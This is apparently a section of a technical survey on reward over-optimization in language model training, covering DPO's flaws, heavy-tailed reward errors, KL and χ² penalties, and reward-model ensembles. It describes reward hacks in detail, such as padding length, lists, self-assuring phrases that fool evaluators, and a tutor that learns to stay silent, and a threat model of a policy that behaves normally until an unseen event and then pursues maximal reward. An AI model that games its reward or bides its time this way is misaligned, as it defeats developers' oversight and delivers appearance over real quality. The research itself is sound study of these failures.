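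PPO applies its KL penalty to responses sampled from the policy being trained, whereas DPO uses the reference only to compute ratios for responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. Suppose the reference gives each response a third of the time. Any policy that gives the first two equally often then has a margin of 0 on both comparisons and the lowest possible loss. That includes the reference itself, but also a policy that gives the first two 1% of the time each and the third, which appears in neither comparison, 98% of the time. DPO's loss is the same for both policies, even though the KL divergence between them is 0.99 nats.

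They reproduced this in a small tree of choices, with three actions at each step and a dataset containing one comparison between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths absent from the data, while the probability of both recorded paths fell. In language models, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implied reward ranked pairs of responses predicted win rate among models of the same size.

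A tight limit on KL divergence can strengthen one form of reward hacking, the exploitation of response length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted a response's implied reward better for small models and for policies held closer to the reference. They hypothesize that policies with limited capacity or a tight KL limit rely on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones. Correcting for length changed which policies performed well at a given KL divergence, but performance still declined with over-optimization.

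### Repairs for DPO

Since DPO goes wrong on responses the data barely cover, theorists have looked for versions whose errors depend on the data only where the data are good. The relevant quantity is the concentrability of a target policy,

C = Σ_y π(y)² / π_data(y)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the compared responses. C equals the χ² divergence of the policy from that distribution plus 1. In the example with three answers, where the reference gives the ordinary answer 90% of the time, the better one 9.9% and the hack 0.1%, a policy that always gives the better answer has C = 10.1. The worst possible policy, which always gives the hack, has C = 1,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C. A method whose guarantee depends on the worst policy therefore needs about a hundred times as much data here as one whose guarantee depends only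 on the good policy.

Plain DPO has the first kind of guarantee. The χ² preference optimization of Huang and colleagues has the second kind, provided the compared responses came from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that developers often break this condition. For example, the popular public dataset UltraFeedback contains responses from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

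Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using a separate LoRA adapter. For each response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives, after correcting each policy for an offset that varies by prompt, and then rescales these minimums to add up to 1. If one policy gives a response 40% of the time and another gives it 1% of the time, its value before rescaling is 1%. Because summing over all responses is infeasible, PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability, which is 1/40 if the response in this example came from the first policy. This takes many attempts when the policies disagree strongly, so the main experiments use a faster version that applies the minimum token by token.

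On a benchmark of general instructions, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply for every starting model. With enough policies, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. A Llama model needed three policies, and the other 7-billion-parameter models needed two. Splitting the data among more policies made two of the models worse, since each policy then had fewer comparisons to learn from. The next table gives the win rates at each method's best epoch.

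| initial model | PEPO | χ² preference optimization | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is probably real on this dataset, whose responses do not come from the reference policy. The theory does not fully explain the lead, because its guarantee holds only for a finite table of prompts and responses and for the slower sampling method. The guarantee also requires a number of policies that grows with the logarithm of the table's size. Even for one prompt with three possible responses, the formula gives 19 policies at 95% confidence, while the experiments used two or three.

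### When reward errors have heavy tails

How well the penalty works also depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as a response's true quality plus an error, and analyzes how much proxy reward a policy can gain within a given KL divergence. That gain depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, and light-tailed if they become rare at least exponentially fast.

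If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of all responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down the probability of the rest. The average rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of responses now score more than t. The KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t)·log(1/q), where q is the probability that a response from the reference scores above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

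Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² under the reference policy. Each row of the table describes a policy that moves enough probability above t to raise the average proxy reward by at least 10. The last column shows the most that the same KL divergence could add to the average if the reference's rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

| t | reference exceeds t | new policy exceeds t | KL divergence (nats) | most a normal reward could gain |
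|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1% | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 0.017 |

The gain in each row is close to 20, because responses that score above t average 2t here. Raising β does not help. Even at β = 100, the last policy gains about 20 points and its KL penalty is only 0.015. A KL budget does not help either, since any budget above zero allows policies like these.

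The normal column uses the limit given earlier for normal distributions, a gain of at most σ√(2K) for a standard deviation σ and a KL divergence K. Raising a normal reward by 10 standard deviations therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats, while the gain in a heavy-tailed reward has no such limit. The KL penalty's guarantee against overrated answers also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, because the term it subtracts, β log E_ref[e^(error/β)], is then infinite for every β.

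If the error is heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, a policy can earn a very high proxy reward at a small KL divergence while its average true quality stays close to the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove this by showing that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only a little when the KL divergence is small. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They do not claim that training must produce such a policy, since many other policies also score highly, and training might instead increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, with real gains in quality. A fixed KL limit seems riskier to them because, once the average proxy reward is large, a policy that has reached the limit gains more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

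The result for light tails is more encouraging but requires stronger assumptions. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so over-optimization could not happen. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a different model of optimization, which accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as best-of-n does. Raising the threshold raises quality without limit if errors are independent and light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, a high score is nearly always due to one extreme error, and average quality falls back to that of the reference policy.

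Stricter selection can stop improving quality even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unbiased, if those errors aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that makes no error on very good or very bad responses but is noisy on middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the noise, with standard deviation 2, affects only responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1. A very high score then almost always comes from a middling response with a large positive error, because such errors are more common than equally high quality. However strict the score threshold, the accepted responses can't average much more than 1 in quality.

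The team tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts sampled from a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent the output of a reference policy.

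A sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million responses, so the team also searched for high-scoring texts with a method developed for finding attacks on language models. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under that model. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, the opposite of the trade in the table.

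These measurements suggest that the two models tested have light tails, though a stronger search might find worse texts. Heavy tails are therefore probably not why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute that fall to dependence between error and quality, since responses that exploit a reward model may have features that make them bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

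A bounded or light-tailed reward avoids the heavy-tail problem. If every score lies within a range of width w, a KL divergence of K can raise the average by at most w√(K/2). With scores limited to a range of 10, the 0.00015 nats in the last row of the table could raise the average by at most 0.09 points, rather than 20. But the bound does not prevent ordinary over-optimization. In the running example, the three answers had proxy rewards between 1 and 6, and the true reward still collapsed at β = 0.5. Limiting the range can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading system whose true reward is profit, which has heavy tails. Clipped rewards would not reflect the full size of its largest gains and losses.

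### When the reference only imitates

Apart from heavy tails in the reward, the reference can also be faulty, because it is usually a model trained to predict human-written text and only approximates how people behave. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to this approximation, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the policy stays close to the people themselves, which is what a developer wants in principle. If a trusted person never takes some action, but the reference takes it once in 100 times and the policy matches the reference, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0. The person's divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats, so the reference is an excellent imitation by the usual standard, yet the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

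Their argument for why this gets dangerous uses an idealized predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis about how the person acts, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has not yet happened, then predicts that the person will pursue the highest possible reward. Both fit the recorded behaviour equally well. The second program is longer by Δ, the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the level of reward to aim for, so the predictor must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

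A policy that waits for the event and then follows the second program diverges from the reference by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over its whole life. If Δ is 30, a lifetime budget of 21 nats is enough to allow this. The bound does not depend on the person's actual character. More data about the person hardly helps, because it only shortens the list of events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

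They do not conclude that another distance would be better. A cap on total variation behaves worse even with a perfect reference, because the best policy under the cap raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward. Such a policy can spend 1% of its time on an action the person never takes while adding only 0.01 to the total variation distance. The KL penalty would rule out such an action if its reference probability were zero, but a careful imitator rarely gives any action zero probability.

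No real model is an ideal predictor, so the team tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The base model acted as a student and a policy trained with PPO acted as the teacher. The policy's reward for each student reply was a positivity score from 0 to 1, assigned by a small sentiment model. The reference model was Mixtral itself. A constant penalty weight β was hard to tune because either the policy found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. The team therefore built a network whose KL divergence could not exceed a fixed budget over the whole 256-token conversation, and tried budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

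With 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies earned the neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, the base model itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

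A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that share of the conversations in the training data, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference model that imitates it. Lengthening conversations under the same total budget left empty replies equally common with 10 nats and made them more common with 20. A small average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance if the total is large enough to allow one lasting change in behaviour.

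GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons and to that of the 10-nat policy in 85%. The experiment does not test the claim that the highest-reward behaviour is simple, because silence is simple for reasons specific to this reward. The reward was also deliberately poor, so the result shows how little KL divergence a policy needs to exploit a bad reward, but not how often this happens with good reward models.

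The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. If one hypothesis gives an action a probability of 0 and another gives it 2%, a Bayesian mixture with equal weights gives it 1%, and the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy's KL divergence from the person is no larger than its KL divergence from this imitator.

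Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of imitators might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every plausible hypothesis. The method can also need human help indefinitely, although the probability that it asks for help shrinks over time. Keeping a policy close to human behaviour also limits how far it can surpass people.

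### Actions taken and states reached

In a single-turn chat, the policy writes one response to the user's prompt. It has no influence over which prompts arrive, so a penalty on changes in its responses covers every change it can cause. An agent that acts over many steps also changes the situations it will face. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that the penalty for such an agent should apply to the policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions it goes through, and not only to its choice of action in each state.

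A policy can stay close to the reference at each decision and still reach very different states. For example, if an agent makes 100 dosing decisions and the reference gives a slightly low dose half the time, a policy that does so 60% of the time is only 0.02 nats from the reference at each decision. But the patient receives more than 55 low doses in 82% of runs, compared with 14% under the reference. If that many low doses is dangerous, the policy usually reaches a dangerous state that the reference rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

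Their own guarantee starts from a definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference's. Let ρ be that correlation, and measure each reward's gain in units of its standard deviation under the reference. Then for any policy,

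true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

where χ² is the average, over what the policy does, of its probability ratio to the reference, minus 1. The ratio is between occupancy measures. A proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a weaker penalty, and the formula gives the weight: the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − ρ²).

The running example shows what changes when χ² replaces KL. It involves a single choice, so occupancy and action probabilities coincide. The proxy reward is 1 for the ordinary answer, 2 for the better answer and 6 for the hack. The true rewards are the same except that the hack gets 0. Although the proxy is badly wrong about the hack, its correlation with the true reward is still 0.83 because the reference policy rarely produces the hack. With the weight from the formula, about 0.19, the best policy gives the better answer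 90.5% of the time, the hack 9.5% and the ordinary answer never. Its true reward is 1.81, and the theorem guarantees at least 1.65. With the KL penalty, no value of β achieves a true reward above 1.15.

The difference arises because χ² penalizes the probability ratio itself, while KL penalizes its logarithm. Under KL, the penalty per use for making the hack 95 times as likely is about twice the penalty for making the better answer 9 times as likely. Under χ², it is over ten times as large. The policy can therefore make a moderately rare good answer much more likely without making a very rare bad one common. But the hack is still 95 times as frequent as before, which a developer may not accept if it does real harm. The correct penalty weight also depends on the proxy reward's correlation with the true reward, which developers do not know.

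The same property helps with heavy tails. As the threshold in the earlier table rises, the policies' KL divergence goes to zero, but their χ² divergence stays at about 100. A policy's gain can't exceed the reward's standard deviation times √χ². This protection ends when the standard deviation is infinite and extreme rewards are even more common than in the table.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments:

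- traffic control, where the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes, and the unpenalized policy had self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved freely
- pandemic control, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions
- insulin dosing for a simulated patient, where the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health
- chat, with a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy
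- a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes and earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. In chat, the two KL columns are the same by definition.

| environment | reference policy | no penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions | trained on the true reward |
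|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up worse than its reference in every environment. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented this, but in the pandemic and insulin environments the policy did no better than its reference. Penalizing the states and actions reached improved on the reference in all four multi-step environments, and for insulin it recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward. A KL penalty on states alone did better still in the pandemic environment, at −10.24, but a χ² penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference in traffic.

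The chat result is much weaker evidence for χ². It beat KL by 0.13 points, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, although the χ² runs varied less. The table also shows each method at the coefficient that gave the best true reward, and a developer can't observe true reward. In the sweeps, χ² and the penalties on states reached worked over a wider range of coefficients than the penalty on actions, which matters more in practice than the best value. Huang and colleagues had supported χ² mainly with theory, and the chat experiment tests it with reinforcement learning on a single pair of reward models.

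Penalizing states is harder to implement. A language model's action probabilities can be computed exactly, but how often a policy reaches a given state has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's, and use its output to estimate the log ratio of how often the two policies visit them. The penalty's accuracy therefore depends on that network, which has to be retrained as the policy changes. They expect the distinction between penalizing states and penalizing actions to matter for language models once developers train them over multi-turn conversations or with tools, where an agent's messages and commands determine what it sees next, but none of their five environments has a language model acting over several steps.

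## How well ensembles limit over-optimization

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point but does not correct the reward model's errors. An ensemble is meant to make the reward harder to exploit. In experiments, ensembles delay over-optimization and make it milder, but some reward hacks raise every member's score at once.

### Reward models that agree until optimization begins

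Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using their 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, and summarizing news articles. The reward models for the first two learned from human comparisons, while those for the third scored whether each summary was consistent with its article. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for both summarization tasks and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for the assistant task.

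Two larger models judged the results. The team fine-tuned the largest T5 model on the same data as the reward models, and prompted PaLM 2 Large, which had not been trained on that data, to choose the better of two responses.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data but differed when used to select responses. Each 3-billion-parameter model picked the summary it scored highest from 64 Reddit summaries. Its own scores averaged 0.67 for a random summary and 2.88 for its pick. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when models from other runs did the scoring. The share was 20% for the smallest models and 26% for the middle size, so larger models did not solve the problem.

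Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, so they test a reward model only on the kind of response it was trained on. Selection favors responses with unusually high scores, and a response can get such a score through an error peculiar to the model scoring it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the policy starts writing responses that the comparisons never covered. In one experiment, pairs of reward models ranked the policy's summaries at intervals during PPO. Their rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty coefficient β was low and when the two models came from different pretraining runs.

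### What the ensembles gained

The table shows how often a response selected by a five-member ensemble beat one from the initial policy, according to the largest T5 model. All the reward models have 3 billion parameters. The ensemble selected each summary from 64 candidates and each assistant reply from 32.

| rule | summaries, pretraining seeds | summaries, fine-tuning seeds | replies, pretraining seeds | replies, fine-tuning seeds |
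|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| single model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

A single model lost 14.7% of the summary comparisons. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds removed about a seventh of those losses, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds removed about a third. The cautious rules did no better than the mean here. They were slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall. Fu and Xue found a similar ranking with PPO and four-member ensembles. They used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the resulting policies with one trained on their best merged reward model. The policy trained on the mean lost to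 it by 4 percentage points, the one trained on UWO by 10 and the one trained on the minimum by 17. Most comparisons ended in ties.

PPO moves the policy much further than best-of-n, so it is the harder test. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β, all for the same number of steps. The next table gives the average score that the largest T5 model assigned to the assistant's replies. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

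| β | 220M, single | 220M, fine-tuning seeds | 220M, pretraining seeds | 3B, single | 3B, fine-tuning seeds | 3B, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

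At a KL penalty of β = 0.3, the policy stays so close to the reference that the choice of reward model hardly matters. As β falls, the ensembles do better than single models. With the smallest reward models, the single model gave its best result at β = 0.1 and the pretraining-seed ensemble at β = 0.05. The ensemble thus worked with half the KL penalty, but at β = 0.025 it over-optimized too. Reward-model size mattered more than ensembling. One 3-billion-parameter model reached 2.32, compared with 1.75 for the best small ensemble, though it has nearly three times as many parameters as the five small models together.

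When the T5 judge compared outputs, pretraining-seed ensembles over-optimized only if their members were the smallest models. PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimization, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors and missed the over-optimization. With best-of-n, PaLM 2 still rated ensembles significantly better than single models on both tasks, but it rated pretraining-seed ensembles significantly better than fine-tuning-seed ensembles only for summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles than *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used a gold model's labels instead of human ones.

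Ensembles helped little with factual consistency in news summaries, and the two kinds did about equally well. The team suspects that every reward model led the policy to write shorter summaries, since these make fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Hacks that survive averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the responses. They used reward models with 770 million parameters and compared the preference data with responses from policies trained against either the pretraining-seed ensemble or its individual members.

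- In the assistant's replies, the share containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. The 8% figure was the same for preferred and rejected replies, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favor lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Labelers had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training turned this mild preference into a large one.
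- News summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers.

The ensemble's policy showed all of these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the members shared the errors, so combining their scores could not remove them. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because lists rose to about half of the replies with only three of the five members. The ensemble in this test used the mean score, and a more cautious rule might have held lists back. Length changed with every member.

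An ensemble can miss over-optimization even when its members aren't identical. Suppose the preferred summaries in the data are usually a little longer, and five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. All five fit the data well because the summaries there differ by only a few dozen characters. If the policy then writes 500 extra characters, the members add 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 points, so the mean is 5, the minimum is 4 and UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 4.75. The reward rises sharply under all three rules, even if readers stopped benefiting after the first 100 characters.

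The spread between the members grows with distance from the data, but so does their mean. Because the variance grows with the square of the distance, UWO would eventually start to penalize extra length, but in this example only after 5,000 extra characters. The members' predicted probabilities also become more extreme with distance. Near the data, they give a longer summary a little over a 50% chance of being preferred, and at 500 extra characters they all give it at least 98%. The comparisons showed that longer summaries were preferred but not where that preference ends, so no member learned that it ends.

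### What disagreement cannot reveal

A short argument by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows that no analysis of the members' scores can expose a shared error. Write the score that model j gives a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

where q is the response's true quality, b_j is the model's offset for that prompt and e_j is its error on that response. Now add some amount h to the quality and subtract h from every model's error. All the scores stay the same. Five scores of 6 for a strange answer could mean a quality of 6 with no errors, or a quality of 0 with an error of 6 in each model. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

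The same framework shows how much averaging can help. Suppose each of k models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² · ( 1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k )

and the average variance of the scores around their mean, which is the disagreement that a developer can observe, is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

With k = 5 and ρ = 0.8, averaging leaves a variance of 0.84σ², a reduction of only 16%. The five models reduce variance about as much as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent models would. Adding more members with the same correlation barely helps, since even an infinite number would match only 1.25 independent models.

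| correlation ρ | error variance of the mean of five | disagreement | equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 0.16σ² | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.96σ² | 0.04σ² | 1.04 |

The error variance of the ensemble mean and the variance from disagreement between models always add up to σ², because disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes. As the models share more of their errors, the mean gets less reliable and the disagreement shrinks, so a variance penalty is smallest when the shared error is largest. If ρ = 0.8 but a developer assumes the errors are independent, they would estimate the mean's error variance at 0.04σ², which is 1/21 of its true value.

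Optimization makes the remaining error worse. Let v be the error variance of the ensemble's mean, and suppose the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors z_1, …, z_n are normal with average zero, then for any t > 0

average of max z_i ≤ (1/t) · log( n · e^(t²v/2) ) = (log n)/t + tv/2

which is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v). The largest error among the n responses is therefore at most √(2v log n) on average. Apart from the offsets, this also limits how much the score overstates the quality of the selected response. That response can fall short of the best of the n by at most twice as much. The proof covers any errors whose tails are at least as light as a normal distribution's.

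With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the limit on overstatement is 3.72 points for one model, 3.41 for five models with ρ = 0.8 and 1.66 for five models with independent errors. The same limit holds for any policy if its KL divergence from the reference replaces log n. An ensemble lowers the limit by reducing v, and a KL budget lowers it by capping the divergence. Halving the KL divergence lowers the limit by 29%, whereas replacing one model with five at ρ = 0.8 lowers it by 8%.

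The upper limit on lost quality is loose. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of its limit. These limits require the errors to keep the same distribution throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches guided by earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found. Training a policy can violate this condition by moving it toward responses absent from the reward models' training data.

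### Whether disagreement tracks error

Shared errors would matter less if disagreement between ensemble members still revealed most of their mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They took copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a newly initialized last layer, and fine-tuned them on the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues collected.

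Measuring error requires knowing the true chance that a labeler prefers one summary to another. The team therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on a subset of the data with labels drawn from those predictions. For each comparison, the team measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted preference and the true one, and its uncertainty as the variance between members. The rank correlation between error and uncertainty was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so uncertainty explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on a different random half of the comparisons did not help significantly.

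The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated: when it gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, labelers preferred it about 80% of the time. The members' disagreement added little to this. Gleave and Irving also let the ensemble choose which 4,096 comparisons people should label, favoring those on which its members disagreed. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. Afrin and Shihab similarly chose DPO prompts on which reward models disagreed most, and found a gain of 0.023 in a held-out model's score, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three training runs are too few to tell whether the gain is useful or zero.

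Gleave and Irving blame the shared pretrained model. Fine-tuning from it saves data because each ensemble member stays close to it, but this also makes the members alike. They suggested training several language models from scratch instead, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did. Gleave and Irving's own test covered only summarization, and it missed any errors that the ensemble shared with the stand-in for truth. But it used ordinary summaries rather than ones that a policy had optimized, so it tested disagreement where ensembles should be most reliable.

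### More varied models

The results with pretraining seeds suggest that more varied members would help further. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the aligned policy's gain in learned reward closer to its gain in true reward. The theorem assumes that the members are drawn independently from a distribution of approximations to the perfect reward. Reward models trained with different seeds are independent in one sense, but they all learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same language model. If the shared data or starting model leads them all to overrate length, their average converges on a reward that also overrates length.

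Ensemble members with different architectures and developers share fewer errors. Afrin and Shihab combined four open reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They scored answers from two small language models and used a fifth reward model, built on Llama, as a stand-in for true quality. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, as if each pair had a correlation of about 0.56. They then selected the highest-scoring of 32 answers. For one language model, the score overstated the selected answer's quality by 1.19 with one reward model and by 0.80 with four. For the other, the overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69. The gap in quality between the selected answer and the best available one shrank much less, by 10% and 16%.

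The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the stand-in for true quality adds the same amount to every member's apparent error, so it looks exactly like an error the members share. They avoided this by using 320 school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models picked the best by six different rules. They fitted and tuned the rules on 120 of the problems and tested them on another 120.

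| rule | correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| best single model | 7.5% |
| mean | 10.0% |
| minimum | 10.8% |
| mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 10.8% |
| weights that minimize error variance | 10.8% |
| a method that models shared causes of error | 9.2% |

No rule beat the plain mean by more than chance would explain. Averaged over the possible choices of reward models, five models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, and even the best rules found it in fewer than a third of those cases. However, the language model solved only 3% of the problems in general, and the rules might differ more with a stronger one.

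Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested different model families under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open base model, on grade-school mathematics without giving it the answers. A language model, the evaluator, received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first Qwen3-4B served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as the reward kept rising. It had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

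The team then averaged the rewards of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. This happened even though the averaging rule was fairly cautious. It used logarithms, so three evaluators at 90% and one at 1% give the same reward as four at 29%. The result shows that a policy can find a hack that works on models from different developers, and that these models can share a tendency to accept confident claims. It doesn't show how reward models from four families would perform with a KL penalty, because the evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, and the training loss contained no KL penalty.

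Varying the members can also conflict with making each one good. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the uncertainty estimates of ensembles and Bayesian methods, including how often they are confidently wrong. A method is confidently wrong when it ranks two responses in the wrong order and the responses' ranges of plausible scores don't overlap. Model size and the starting model affected the quality of the estimates most, and most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned as a reward model. But if all the members start from the same tuned model, they inherit its errors. *RewardUQ* doesn't evaluate policies trained against the reward models, so it can't show whether the better calibration outweighs these shared errors.

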